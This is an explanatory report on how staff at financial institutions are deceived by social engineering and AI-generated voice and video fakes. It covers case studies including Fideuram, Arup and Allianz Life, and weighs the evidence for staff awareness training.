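# Human factors in financial cybersecurity: social engineering, AI-generated deception and staff training

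## How staff at financial institutions are deceived, and what AI adds

Social engineering means deceiving a person into acting against their own or their employer's interest, instead of breaking into a computer system. Banks, insurers, fund managers and payment firms are obvious targets because their employees routinely move large sums and open confidential records. The basic tricks are older than the internet, but in recent years criminals have been able to buy or rent cheap software that writes fluent messages, imitates a particular person's voice or alters a face on a video call.

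Specialists disagree about how to defend against these frauds. Some see employees as the weak point and want to train them. Others say employers put staff in situations where anyone would sometimes fail, and should fix those situations first. There is also a case for checking payments and identities in ways that work even when an employee has been deceived. Choosing between these approaches requires some knowledge of how the frauds work and how banks make payments.

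### The forms of attack, and what attackers want

Most attacks on staff involve phishing, which means sending a deceptive message to get the recipient to click a link, open a file, give up a password or make a payment. An ordinary phishing email may go to thousands of people. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one chosen person and may mention a real client or project. Voice phishing, or vishing, is the same deception by telephone or voice message.

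In executive impersonation fraud, a criminal poses as a senior manager or adviser to make an employee send money. Senior staff can be deceived too. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, believed he was talking to a lawyer in a fraud that cost nearly €100 million. When the criminal makes contact by email, official statistics usually count the fraud as business email compromise. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines this category broadly, as scams on people and businesses that regularly send wire transfers, and includes hijacked email accounts, phone numbers and virtual meetings.

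A deepfake is audio, an image or video that AI has generated or altered to make a real person appear to say or do something they did not. A voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, is one kind of deepfake.

Attackers want either a payment or access to systems and data. Guidance on deepfakes from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, summarised in IBM's *Are successful deepfake scams more common than we realize?*, likewise separates impersonation for financial gain from impersonation to gain access. Attackers can use the same deepfake of an executive for either purpose. *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector*, from FS-ISAC, the body through which financial firms share threat information, lists both fund transfers and requests for non-public information.

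A large payment normally needs several people's agreement, and a missing sum shows up in the accounts. An attacker who wants access to systems may only need to persuade one help-desk worker to reset a password, and the damage can surface months later. The FBI also describes job applicants who seem to fake their voices in online interviews, generally to get into the employer's private network.

### The stages of a deception

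This kind of fraud usually has six stages, from choosing a target to moving the money. AI changes the middle stages much more than the first and last.

The attacker starts by picking someone who can do what the fraud requires. For a payment, that means a person in treasury, the department that manages a firm's own cash, or in accounts payable, which pays suppliers. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for treasury staff, surveyed 465 practitioners in January 2026, about 15% of them in banking, financial services or insurance. AFP (2026) reports that fraudulent calls to their organisations went to treasury, accounts payable and call centres. An attacker can find such people from public job titles without AI. Text generation probably makes less senior staff and smaller institutions more worthwhile targets, since a personal approach to a mid-level manager at a small credit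 union no longer takes hours of work.

The attacker next researches the target, collecting names, reporting lines, suppliers, travel dates and the house style of internal emails. Much of this is public, and the attacker can get some of it by asking. Respondents to the AFP survey described calls in which the caller tried to learn the company's structure, finance staff's names or payment processes to prepare a later fraud. A language model can sort such material quickly. To clone a voice, the attacker also needs a recording of the person to be imitated. Three to ten seconds of good audio can be enough, according to U.S. Bank, and twenty minutes or more make a better copy. An executive who speaks on earnings calls or at conferences has already provided enough audio for the better copy.

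The attacker then makes first contact, often with AI-written text. Chat generators can quickly produce official-sounding emails in a chief executive's style, as the FBI notes, and they remove the bad grammar that staff once learned to look for. They also let one criminal send a different email to each of many people. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) describes an "urgent" and perfectly worded payment request that reached a man while his boss, the supposed sender, sat next to him. Some attackers don't need AI because they have taken over a supplier's mailbox and can write from the real address, often in the middle of a real conversation.

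Once the target answers, the attacker has to give them a reason to pay, preferably quickly and without telling anyone. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, a blog post by Brinsa, quotes a federal indictment over an alleged $129 million fraud. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank received an email in the chief executive's name: "We need to loop you into a deal we've been working on." The email came with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. The fake lawyer had a handwritten script. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed, the lawyer was to reply that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet.

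AI matters most at this stage because employees used to rely on a familiar voice as a check. An employee who doubted an email could be reassured by a call from the boss. Now an attacker can make that call with a cloned voice and alter live video to show a matching face. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), commercial cloning tools have made such attacks easier to carry out and allow them to adapt in real time, so the attacker can answer questions, which was impossible with a recording. Live fakes still have flaws. In the job interviews that the FBI describes, lip movements did not fully match the speech, and the sound of coughs or sneezes did not match the video.

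The request is a short one, such as to pay an invoice, replace bank details or approve a login. AI adds little to this step. A transfer that an employee enters because of a cloned voice goes through the same controls as any other transfer. In the New York case, the employee authorised a wire, but the back office stopped it. According to Brinsa, prosecutors say the group was after about $2.85 million.

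If the victim sends the money, it lands in an account that the criminals control or borrow, and they try to move it on before anyone notices. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri received false wire instructions for more than $1.3 million. The owner of the receiving account was the victim of a different scam and had been told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. The FBI had the funds frozen in time. Across 2025 its recovery team acted on 3,900 such incidents, involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and secured freezes on $679 million, or 58%. Synthetic media do not help criminals much at this stage, which depends on bank accounts and speed.

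### How a large payment leaves a bank

Banks send large payments on customers' orders, and they also send their own money to settle trades, fund deals or pay suppliers. Procedures differ between firms, but usually one employee enters the beneficiary, account number, amount and purpose. A different employee must then release the payment, a rule called dual approval. Above a set amount, a senior manager must also sign; 94% of organisations in the AFP survey have a rule of this sort.

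The order also passes through the back office, the department that processes and records what other departments have agreed. Its staff compare the order with the supporting documents, check that the approvers had authority for that amount, and look for account details that differ from those on file. They or their systems also screen the beneficiary against sanctions lists. The bank then sends the instruction through a payment network, and once the wire is completed it is hard to reverse.

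Some requests call for a callback, in which an employee contacts the supposed sender on a number already on file, never on one supplied in the request. The check depends on using the number on file. One respondent told AFP that accounts payable had "confirmed" an emailed change to a client's bank details by calling the number in the same email. The firm avoided a loss by luck. Its system failed to save the new details correctly, so the first payment went to the real client, and when the fraudster demanded another, the fraudulent account could not accept wires.

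Dual approval can also fail if both approvers see only the same false invoice. Another respondent described a criminal who took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". Many finance staff can make some payments without a second approver. In a survey by the payments-software firm Medius, reported in ITPro's *Financial services workers are facing a wave of deepfake scams*, 70% said they could make transactions independently.

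A treasury or accounts employee is a much better target than a cashier. Cashiers mostly serve customers in person, can handle only limited amounts, and must refer anything unusual to a supervisor. Treasury staff send large sums to distant accounts all day and take instructions by email and telephone. Some also work on confidential deals, where a request for secrecy does not sound odd.

### How an awareness programme works

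The standard defence against these deceptions is an awareness programme based on annual training, a compulsory course that usually consists of online videos and a quiz. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents US state bank regulators, calls a yearly course the long-accepted minimum. Its *Cybersecurity Awareness Training* cites a vendor's figure that human error contributed to 95% of cyber incidents in 2024, as well as professional advice to train every four to six months. It recommends that training include senior managers and board members, since criminals target them, and that staff be able to report mistakes without fear of reprisal.

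Between training courses, many employers run phishing simulations. The security team, or a company it hires, sends staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email. The story the email tells, such as a change to the holiday policy, is called the lure. Software records who clicks. With embedded training, clicking immediately opens a page that explains the trick and points out the signs the employee missed, on the theory that people remember a lesson better just after a mistake.

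Employers judge the results mainly by two figures. The click rate, which some studies call the failure rate, is the share of recipients who click the link. The report rate is the share who report the email to the security team. If 1,000 employees receive a simulated phishing email, 80 click the link and 150 report it, the click rate is 8% and the report rate is 15%. One rate can change without the other, because most employees in this example neither clicked nor reported. Some of them may never have opened the email, which is why CSBS also lists the open rate.

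In the AFP survey, 84% of organisations give extra training or reprimands to employees who repeatedly fail simulations or open phishing emails, and 35% dismiss them. Yet a click rate depends heavily on the lure, so an employer can lower it by sending easier tests. The rate also measures only clicks, and an employee who never clicks a bad link may still wire money after a fraudulent telephone call.

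### How common these frauds are

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, the latest year with official figures. Losses were $3.05 billion, compared with $2.77 billion in 2024 and $2.95 billion in 2023. Only investment fraud caused larger losses. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) reports total losses of $55 billion from October 2013 to December 2023. In 2025, 135 of the complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for $30 million, about 1% of that year's losses.

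That 1% is almost certainly too low. The FBI applies its AI label when the information reported refers to AI, and someone who receives a well-written email cannot tell whether AI wrote it. The FBI says many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. The label also covers more than AI-generated voice and video, although U.S. Bank describes the 22,000 AI-related complaints of all types that way. A complaint about text written by a chatbot would also count.

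The $3.05 billion covers only losses that victims reported, and it combines those of companies, home buyers and city governments, with no separate total for banks or insurers. It may leave out thefts of access, because each complaint gets a single crime type and a deception that ends in stolen records can be counted as a data breach.

*1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents* (Wilson, 2026) popularised the figure in its title in September 2026. The figure comes from a survey by Tandem, which sells compliance software and phishing training to financial institutions. Tandem polled 85 people during its own webinar on deepfakes and asked whether their organisation had experienced a "suspected or confirmed deepfake, voice cloning, or AI impersonation attempt". A quarter said yes, 52% said no and 21% did not know.

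One in four is about 21 of the 85 respondents, and a suspicious call that an employee hung up on counts as a yes. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way. This sample was not random, because the respondents had chosen to attend a webinar on deepfakes, and they may well have come because something had happened at work. On the other hand, there could also have been real attempts among the "don't know" answers.

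Other surveys report much lower and much higher figures. Among organisations that experienced payments fraud in 2025, AFP found that 7% named a deepfake attempt as a source, rising to 13% of large companies with more than 100 payment accounts. ITPro reports that nearly two-thirds of the finance professionals in the Medius survey said deepfake fraud had targeted them. The surveys' populations and questions differ too much to average the results meaningfully. The AFP figure has the largest known sample and covers a defined year, but most of its respondents work outside the financial sector, and all such surveys miss deepfakes that nobody noticed.

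## Frauds on financial firms, step by step

Court documents, police statements and press reports describe a few frauds in enough detail to follow them from the first message to the last payment. Unlike surveys, which count attempts without describing them, these accounts include the story the criminals told and the checks they had to get past.

### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private bank of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest lender. The fraud took place in February 2026 but became public only when the newspaper Corriere della Sera reported it on 25 September. The best record of the case is a Milan court's decree ordering the seizure of some of the money. A judge signed it in May, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026). It is only five pages long, according to Zazoom's *Una telefonata dall’ad di Intesa* (2026), an extract from the newspaper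 Il Fatto Quotidiano. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) retells the decree with dates and amounts. It appeared on an obscure website, but its figures add up, unlike those in better-known outlets.

On 23 February Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo. The number was not the one Molesini knew, but the familiar tone and the references in the message convinced him. The impostor wrote that Intesa was urgently buying an international bank, and that the payments had to go through Fideuram so that the deal would not leak. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows Corriere della Sera, gives the impostor's reason as technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting directly. Either reason would explain to Molesini why a parent company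 needed its subsidiary to pay.

The amount was not an obvious warning sign either. According to Il Post, a sum close to €100 million is normal for this kind of deal, and a bank that manages €450 billion could easily afford it, although most of that money belongs to clients.

A caller then introduced himself as Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the Italian office of A&O Shearman, a large international law firm. Molesini knew the real Nastasi personally and thought he recognised his voice. The caller asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent him a power of attorney, apparently signed by Intesa's top management, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper. The criminals who had sent the message in Messina's name were also behind the call and the documents, and the real Nastasi knew nothing about the fraud. To Molesini, the call and the documents seemed to confirm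 the message.

The criminals also deceived the person who would have to carry out the payments, Fideuram's head of finance and treasury. Posing as the chief executive, they told him on WhatsApp that Molesini would soon contact him about urgent and confidential transfers. Molesini's request then matched what the treasury head had already heard. A rule that two people must agree to a payment offers little protection if criminals have already deceived both of them. The published accounts do not describe which approvals Fideuram required for payments of this size, nor do they mention anyone calling Messina on the number that Molesini already had.

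Fideuram sent the first payment, €4.98 million, on the same day as the first message. It went to a Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI in Portugal. Six payments to other Portuguese companies followed on 24 February. On 25 February, Fideuram sent four more, totalling €42.565 million, to a company's account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong. The eleven payments came to €95.18 million. Subtracting the Hong Kong payments leaves about €52.6 million, or 55%, for the Portuguese companies, although most press reports say the money went mainly to China and Hong Kong.

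On 25 February Banco BPI told Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious, and Fideuram's own checks then exposed the fraud. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) and il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) both say Fideuram noticed the problem itself, and neither mentions the Portuguese bank's warning. If Williams has the decree right, Fideuram's controls let payments through for three days, and the first warning came from a bank that had received some of the money. Williams does not give the hour of the warning, so it's unclear whether the four payments to Hong Kong left before it.

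How much Fideuram recovered depended heavily on timing. It got back all of the €42.565 million sent to Hong Kong, which had left on the day of the alarm. The payments to Portugal had left one or two days earlier, and only €13.1 million of that money was still at Banco BPI, which blocked it. The other €39.5 million or so had already been transferred out. Milan prosecutors pursued the blocked money with magistrates in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU agency for judicial cooperation, and the Milan judge ordered its seizure.

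The decree's figures resolve a discrepancy in the press coverage. Reuters reports that €95 million left the bank, about €53 million came back and some €36 million is missing, which leaves €6 million unexplained. il Giornale puts the recovered amount at €59 million, which would close the gap, but the same article mentions only €13 million frozen in Portugal and "over 40 million" blocked in China. In the decree, €42.565 million returned, €13.1 million frozen and about €39.5 million missing add up to €95.18 million. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* also gives the loss as €39.5 million, and the extract from Il Fatto Quotidiano gives €39 million. The €53 million looks like the sum of the two recovered amounts, each rounded down. The €36 million may be only the part that investigators know the criminals converted into cryptocurrency, since the Italian reports that use this figure describe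 the money that way.

Investigators have followed some of the missing money through accounts in Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then through a Canadian money-transfer platform and into two bitcoin wallets, according to Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026), an extract from Corriere della Sera. The trail led to a 48-year-old Israeli man, whom prosecutors are investigating, though Corriere della Sera doubts that the identity is real. Williams reports that investigators traced at least $4,260 to the man himself, credited to an online casino account in his name, but have not yet established whether he controlled the account.

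In 2018 a US court sentenced a man of the same name to 43 months in prison for his part in a ring that posed as executives and persuaded employees to wire money for "secret" corporate takeovers. As Williams notes, this proves nothing about the Fideuram case, but it does show that fraudsters were using the takeover story before convincing voice clones were cheap.

Reuters attributes the claim that the criminals cloned a voice to two unnamed sources and cites no recording or forensic test. Intesa Sanpaolo and Fideuram declined to comment. The reports also disagree about whose voice it was. Reuters, Il Post and il Giornale say it was the lawyer's, while the headline in Il Fatto Quotidiano attributes the call to Messina. A skilled human mimic could perhaps have fooled Molesini too, but he knew the lawyer and could compare the fake voice with the real one, which makes cloning more likely.

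Molesini resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons. He is not under investigation, and il Giornale reports that the bank has apparently taken no action against him.

Besides the Fideuram case, Milan prosecutors have two more inquiries into frauds on Italian banks that used cloned voices, according to il Giornale. In one, a bank manager allegedly authorised the transfer of about €24 million in May 2026, and the authorities recovered part of it in Barcelona after it had passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million, some of which was found in Croatia. According to La Stampa, the two banks are Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. Prosecutors have not so far linked the three inquiries.

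### The New York indictment of November 2026

The best-known American case allegedly involves many more victims. On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment charging three people with wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and money laundering. Police had arrested two in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests are pending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The announcement's title gives the alleged total as $129 million. No court has ruled on the charges, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

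Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the usual sequence. An employee in the accounting department received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which the group used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake chief executive referred the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm and eventually told the employee where to wire the money. The group then converted the money into cryptocurrency.

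The named victims include three financial firms: a bank in Rhode Island, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts and a financial technology company in the United Kingdom. Hospital systems and a pet food company were also victims, so the method did not depend on anything specific to banks.

In its announcement, the Justice Department calls the technology "super intelligence". Brinsa points out that the indictment refers only to artificial intelligence, and the alleged use is ordinary imitation of voices and faces. The rest of the deception needed no AI. The group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, often firms among the 50 largest in the world. An employee who looked up the lawyer would probably find a genuine profile, but that would not prove that the person on the telephone was that lawyer.

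The email to the New York investment bank on 8 October 2024 came through an electronic signature service. This gave the employee a familiar task, signing a nondisclosure agreement, before anyone asked for money. It also told the employee to call the lawyer to arrange a compliance call later that day. Many firms use compliance calls as a safeguard, so this might have reassured a cautious employee.

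One defendant's handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", shows how the fake lawyer was to keep the employee from consulting anyone. In passages Brinsa quotes from the indictment, the lawyer first tells the employee that secrecy matters more under the law because the takeover target is listed on the stock market, and he mentions insider trading. This part of the story is believable because it resembles a real takeover of a listed company. Investment bank staff learn early that the parties restrict who knows about such a deal, since people who trade on the news or pass it on may be breaking the law.

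An employee who accepts that the deal is secret will want to know which colleagues have been told. People who have signed the same agreement can usually discuss the deal with one another, and one of them might notice that something is wrong. The fraudster's scripted answer is that nobody else has signed yet, so the employee has no colleague they can properly ask. The only other person who supposedly knows is the chief executive, whom the employee may believe they have just spoken to.

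The lawyer adds that the chief executive had expected the question, which makes it seem normal and already dealt with, and suggests that the two have discussed the employee personally. Talking to a colleague at the next desk would now mean breaking a signed agreement and going against the boss's wishes. The Fideuram criminals also used a secret acquisition, a confidentiality agreement and the name of a real lawyer, but they began with the chairman and used his rank to get the treasury department to act.

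The New York bank's back office stopped the wire that the employee had authorised, so the group did not get the roughly $2.85 million it sought. About a month later, prosecutors say, the same routine cost the Rhode Island bank about $2.68 million.

The indictment gives the back office only half a sentence and no reason for its decision, according to Brinsa. Someone may have noticed that the receiving account was new, that the paperwork was incomplete or that the employee lacked authority for the amount, or it may have been luck. The Rhode Island bank may have had no comparable check, or its staff may have examined the wire and let it through. If the allegations are true, the two cases show that a bank can withstand the deception of an authorised employee when somebody else can still stop the payment, but not which check is most effective.

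Neither Brinsa nor ABC News reports whether the employees at these two banks heard a cloned voice. Prosecutors allege that the group used AI in the scheme in general, but it may not have needed AI every time.

### Arup, Hong Kong, early 2024

The victim in the case that made faked video meetings widely known was Arup, a British engineering and design company with an office in Hong Kong. Il Post wrongly describes it as a Hong Kong financial institution. The case is still relevant to banks because the person deceived was a finance employee with access to the company's payments.

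In January 2024 the employee received a message, apparently from Arup's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected phishing, which is the reaction awareness courses try to produce. The criminals then invited the employee to a video meeting, where the chief financial officer and several other colleagues seemed to be present. Hong Kong police said that everyone else in the meeting was fake. The familiar faces and voices overcame the employee's doubts.

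The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, to five bank accounts in Hong Kong. The fraud came to light about a week after the first contact, when the employee asked the company's head office about the transaction. Asking head office at first contact would have prevented the loss. In May 2024, Arup confirmed that it was the company police had described. By then, nobody had announced any recovery of the money.

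Police believed that the criminals created the meeting by downloading existing video of the executives and using AI to add false voices. The figures on the screen hardly interacted with the employee, who was asked to introduce themselves and then given instructions before the meeting ended abruptly. The criminals continued by instant message, email and one-to-one calls. The fake did not need to hold a conversation, because a junior person in a meeting with senior managers may not expect to say much. Later tools can produce fakes that respond in real time.

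The presence of several people may have mattered as much as the quality of the images. A victim can doubt one familiar face, but when a group of colleagues all accept the situation, it seems that others have already checked it. The false lawyer served a similar purpose at Fideuram and, allegedly, at the New York bank. In each case, the criminals controlled what looked to the victim like a second source.

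The evidence that AI was used is stronger here than in the Fideuram case, because police described the method publicly after investigating. Arup said that none of its internal systems had been compromised. Its chief information officer later called the incident "technology-enhanced social engineering", which is a fair description, since the criminals deceived an authorised employee into making the payments and did not need to break into the payment system.

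### Allianz Life, July 2025

Allianz Life, a life insurer based in Minneapolis, lost customer records rather than money. On 16 July 2025 an attacker used social engineering to get into the cloud system that held them, which was run by an outside supplier. Allianz Life said the attacker had obtained personal data on most of its 1.4 million US customers, and on financial professionals and some employees. A later notice to state authorities put the total at about 1.5 million people. The stolen data included names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers.

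The company found the intrusion the next day and informed the FBI. It said it had no evidence that the attacker had reached its own network or its policy administration system, which holds the insurance contracts. The separation between systems therefore seems to have limited the damage, although it did not protect the people whose records were in the customer database.

Allianz Life has not disclosed whom the attacker deceived or what the attacker said. Press reports connected the theft to a series of similar attacks on companies that used the same kind of customer database. Google's security researchers had described such attacks in June 2025. The callers posed as IT support staff and persuaded employees to approve a connection between the company's database and software that the attackers controlled. The employees typically believed that this was part of fixing a technical problem. If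 the attack on Allianz Life followed this pattern, an employee with legitimate access approved the connection, so the attackers did not have to break through the database's security.

As with a password reset, one person may be able to approve such a connection in a few minutes, without the safeguards applied to a large payment. Nothing in the request shows how much the company could lose. Calls from IT support are also routine, whereas people remember and mention a call from the chief executive.

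Fideuram asked the receiving banks for help, and they returned or froze more than half of the money. Allianz Life had no similar option, because copied records can't be returned in any useful sense. In August 2025 hackers published data from the theft online. Have I Been Pwned, a service that tracks leaked accounts, counted about 1.1 million email addresses in it. Allianz Life offered the people affected two years of identity monitoring. Criminals can use such data in later frauds, since a caller who knows a person's date of birth and insurer is easier to believe.

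There is no public evidence that the attacker used AI. An ordinary human voice is enough when the caller pretends to be an IT worker the employee has never met. Voice cloning helps mainly when the victim knows the person being imitated.

### Comparing the cases

In every fraud aimed at money, the fraudsters cited a confidential transaction as the reason the employee should not talk to others. The sums, the rank of the people deceived and the evidence that AI was used varied much more.

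| Case | Person deceived | What stopped or exposed it | Outcome | Evidence that AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fideuram, February 2026 | Chairman and head of treasury | Receiving bank's warning, after payments had begun | €95.18m sent; about €39.5m missing | Unnamed sources report a cloned voice |
| New York investment bank, October 2024 | Employee who could authorise wires | Back office, before the money left | Attempt to take about $2.85m failed | Alleged for the scheme, not specifically for this bank |
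| Rhode Island bank, about November 2024 | Not described in detail | Nothing reported | About $2.68m lost | Alleged for the scheme, not specifically for this bank |
| Arup, early 2024 | Finance employee | Employee's question to head office, after 15 transfers | About $25m lost | Police described a faked video meeting |
| Allianz Life, July 2025 | Not disclosed | Company found the intrusion a day later | Data on about 1.5 million people stolen | None made public |

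These cases are not a fair sample of attacks. Firms have little reason to publicise failed attacks, and often say nothing about successful ones until a newspaper or a prosecutor does. Fideuram's loss stayed out of the news for seven months, and its chairman's resignation gave no hint of it. The New York bank's success in stopping a payment is public only because prosecutors included it in a much larger case. Press reports describe fewer than ten of the thousands of companies that the group allegedly targeted. Many of the others may have ignored the first email, telephoned the real chief executive or stopped a payment. Without those cases, nobody can work out how often such frauds succeed or how often a particular check prevents them.

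## The case for training staff as the main defence

The Arup employee suspected phishing until familiar faces in a video meeting removed the doubt. Advocates of training as the main defence want employees to become suspicious more often and to stay suspicious under pressure. They argue that filters miss some deceptive messages, which leaves employees to decide what to do, and that people can learn to decide better. In the New York case, the first email came through an electronic signature service that many firms use, so a filter would have had little reason to block it. Email filters also do not screen telephone calls.

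### How supporters put it

Sarah Gosler, head of "cyber human defense" at the US bank Wells Fargo, writes in *The psychological frontline* that attackers have found a "softer, yet far more potent entry point: your people". Gosler proposes continuous training, simulated phishing emails and calls, rehearsals of whole attacks, and "cyber champions", employees who promote good habits in their own teams. Gosler also wants banks to design systems so that the safe choice is the easiest one.

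The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) describes training as a way to counter "inherent weaknesses in human interaction with computers and data". It advises banks to warn staff about new threats between courses and to follow up with anyone who misses a course. It also says that everyone with access to company systems, including executives, should confirm in writing each year that they have read the rules for using them. CSBS recommends phishing simulations, but not as a substitute for full training.

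Training companies also point to the speed of phishing attacks. KnowBe4's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2025) cites a Verizon finding that the median time to click a malicious link is 21 seconds, and the whole process takes 49 seconds if the victim also has to enter a password or other data. A security team can rarely react that fast, so only the person reading the email can stop the attack at that stage. Sophos' *Phake phishing phundamental or pholly* presents other supporters' argument that simulations train people's instincts and cost much less than a breach.

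Training also matters to employers who rely mainly on procedures. The accounts payable staff who rang the number in a fraudulent email were following a callback procedure without understanding its purpose. Teaching them what a callback is for should be easier than teaching them to recognise every fake.

One of Gosler's own examples shows the limits of this argument. In September 2023 an attacker found a casino employee on LinkedIn, phoned the casino's IT help desk posing as that person, and within ten minutes persuaded staff to reset the employee's login. The ransomware attack that followed cost the casino an estimated $100 million in revenue. Gosler blames a lack of modern training, but also weak identity checks and help-desk staff who may not have felt free to question a caller. Yet the three responses Gosler describes (rehearsals, simulations and a champions programme) do not change what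 a caller has to prove to get a new password.

### What the "human element" figure counts

Supporters of training usually cite statistics. Gosler writes that 95% of breaches involve a human element and that 98% of cyberattacks begin with social engineering. CSBS's 95% figure for human error comes from Mimecast, a company that sells email security and staff training.

The best-known independent count is lower. Verizon, the US telecoms company, analyses cases every year from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025 and finds a human element in 62% of them. The figure was 60% a year earlier, a difference Verizon's analysts consider too small to need explaining. In finance and insurance it was 65% of 1,300 breaches, according to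 the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026).

Verizon counts only unintentional involvement, so its total excludes employees who steal data on purpose. According to Security Boulevard's *The Humanity of Data Breaches* (2025), Verizon's analysts accept that all breaches involve people to some degree, but they leave out automated attacks in which no human was a "gating factor", meaning that the attack did not depend on anyone doing anything.

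This definition covers much more than deception. DomainTools, a company that tracks malicious websites, reproduces the breakdown from Verizon's 2025 edition. Credential abuse, in which an attacker logs in with someone else's password, accounted for 32%, social actions such as phishing for 23%, errors for 14% and interaction with malware for 7%. The categories overlap somewhat. Awareness courses on phishing mainly address the social actions. They may also prevent some credential abuse, since attackers get some passwords by phishing, but other passwords come from malware or earlier breaches. Being good at spotting fakes also does not prevent errors such as sending a customer file to the wrong address.

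Among breaches not caused by errors or deliberate misuse by insiders, Verizon found that 16% began with phishing and 6% with what it calls pretexting, in which the attacker deceives someone in a live exchange, often by telephone. These figures do not directly refute Gosler's 98%, which refers to attacks rather than breaches. But if nearly all attacks began with social engineering, it would be odd for so few successful ones to do so.

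Verizon also defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. That covers the theft from Allianz Life but not a fraud that only moves money, like the one at Arup. The 65% figure for finance is therefore a poor guide to payment fraud, for which it could be too high or too low.

Even an accurate figure for the share of breaches involving people would not show that people caused them. When a help-desk worker resets a password for an impostor, the breach also depends on a rule that required too little proof of identity, and perhaps on an account with access to too many records. In Verizon's data, outside suppliers played a part in 48% of the same breaches, so at least one breach in ten involved both a supplier and the human element. Someone could use the 48% to argue that suppliers are the weak point, with about as much justification as there is for blaming staff.

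The human share of breaches also changes for reasons unrelated to staff. Suppose 62 of 100 breaches involve a person. If firms patched their software faster and prevented 20 of the other 38, the human share would rise to about 78%, even though employees behaved as before.

The statistic also leaves out cost. A bank deciding how to spend its next million dollars needs to know how many losses each option would prevent. American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks* reports that software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as a way into financial firms, with attackers using flaws in 22% of the sector's breaches, phishing in 20% and stolen credentials in 15%. Those shares are close enough that the choice should depend on which problem is cheapest to reduce. Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) nevertheless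 infers the need for staff training directly from the 62% figure. Critics object that such reasoning also blames employees for the situations their employers put them in.

### Learning from a mistake

The case for training depends partly on the claim that people can learn. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed embedded training for phishing in the 2000s. They drew on research into learning, including the principle that people acquire a skill by practising it, preferably in the setting where they will need it. An employee who finds a fake invoice among the real ones in their own inbox gets more realistic practice than someone watching a video.

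Another principle was immediate feedback. A person who learns of a mistake within seconds can still remember what they looked at and why it seemed genuine. Educators call this a teachable moment because someone who has just been fooled has a reason to read the explanation, unlike someone who receives a security notice on an ordinary day. In a 2009 field study with 515 participants, Kumaraguru and colleagues found that people retained what they had learned for at least 28 days.

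The method teaches only the people who click. If 8% click, the other 92% learn nothing from that month's email. Employers also use annual training to reach them, but it lacks both the practice and the timing the theory depends on.

Embedded training also suits email better than conversation. Verizon's analysts warn that pretexting needs different training from phishing, with rules specific to each department. Help-desk workers are expected to be helpful, and advice about checking a sender's address is little use against a persuasive caller. In simulations by telephone or text message, the median click rate was about 2%, compared with 1.4% by email. The telephone and text figure comes from only 35 campaigns, because Verizon struggled to find companies that run them, while the email figure comes from 8,395. Employers have therefore given their staff the least practice at the kind of deception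 used on Fideuram's chairman.

### Before-and-after results

The most detailed favourable study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies through 2024. The companies all belonged to one European group, with businesses ranging from digital media to payment services. The researchers wrote 31 email templates, divided the staff at random into 30 groups and sent each person up to ten simulated phishing emails, each from a different template. Employees who clicked a link, downloaded a file or entered information immediately received an explanation and had to complete a short course before going back to work.

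In January, 8.5% of the emails led to an unsafe action. The rate fell to 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year. The fall from 8.5% to 4.2% is too large to be due to chance. All the emotional and contextual cues the researchers studied, such as an appeal to help a colleague, became less effective at a similar rate, so employees did not simply learn to spot one type of message.

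Still, everyone in the study received training, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. Random assignment determined only which email each person got. The researchers acknowledge that part of the August figure reflects holidays, since about a quarter of the staff were away in any given week and would not have clicked.

The choice of lures also affects the results. Success rates ranged from 0% for two templates to 36% for a fake notification from a project-management program. Only two groups, or roughly 87 people, received that notification, but sending it to both in the same month would have raised that month's overall rate by about two percentage points. A slightly different mix of lures in January and December could therefore account for a good part of the improvement.

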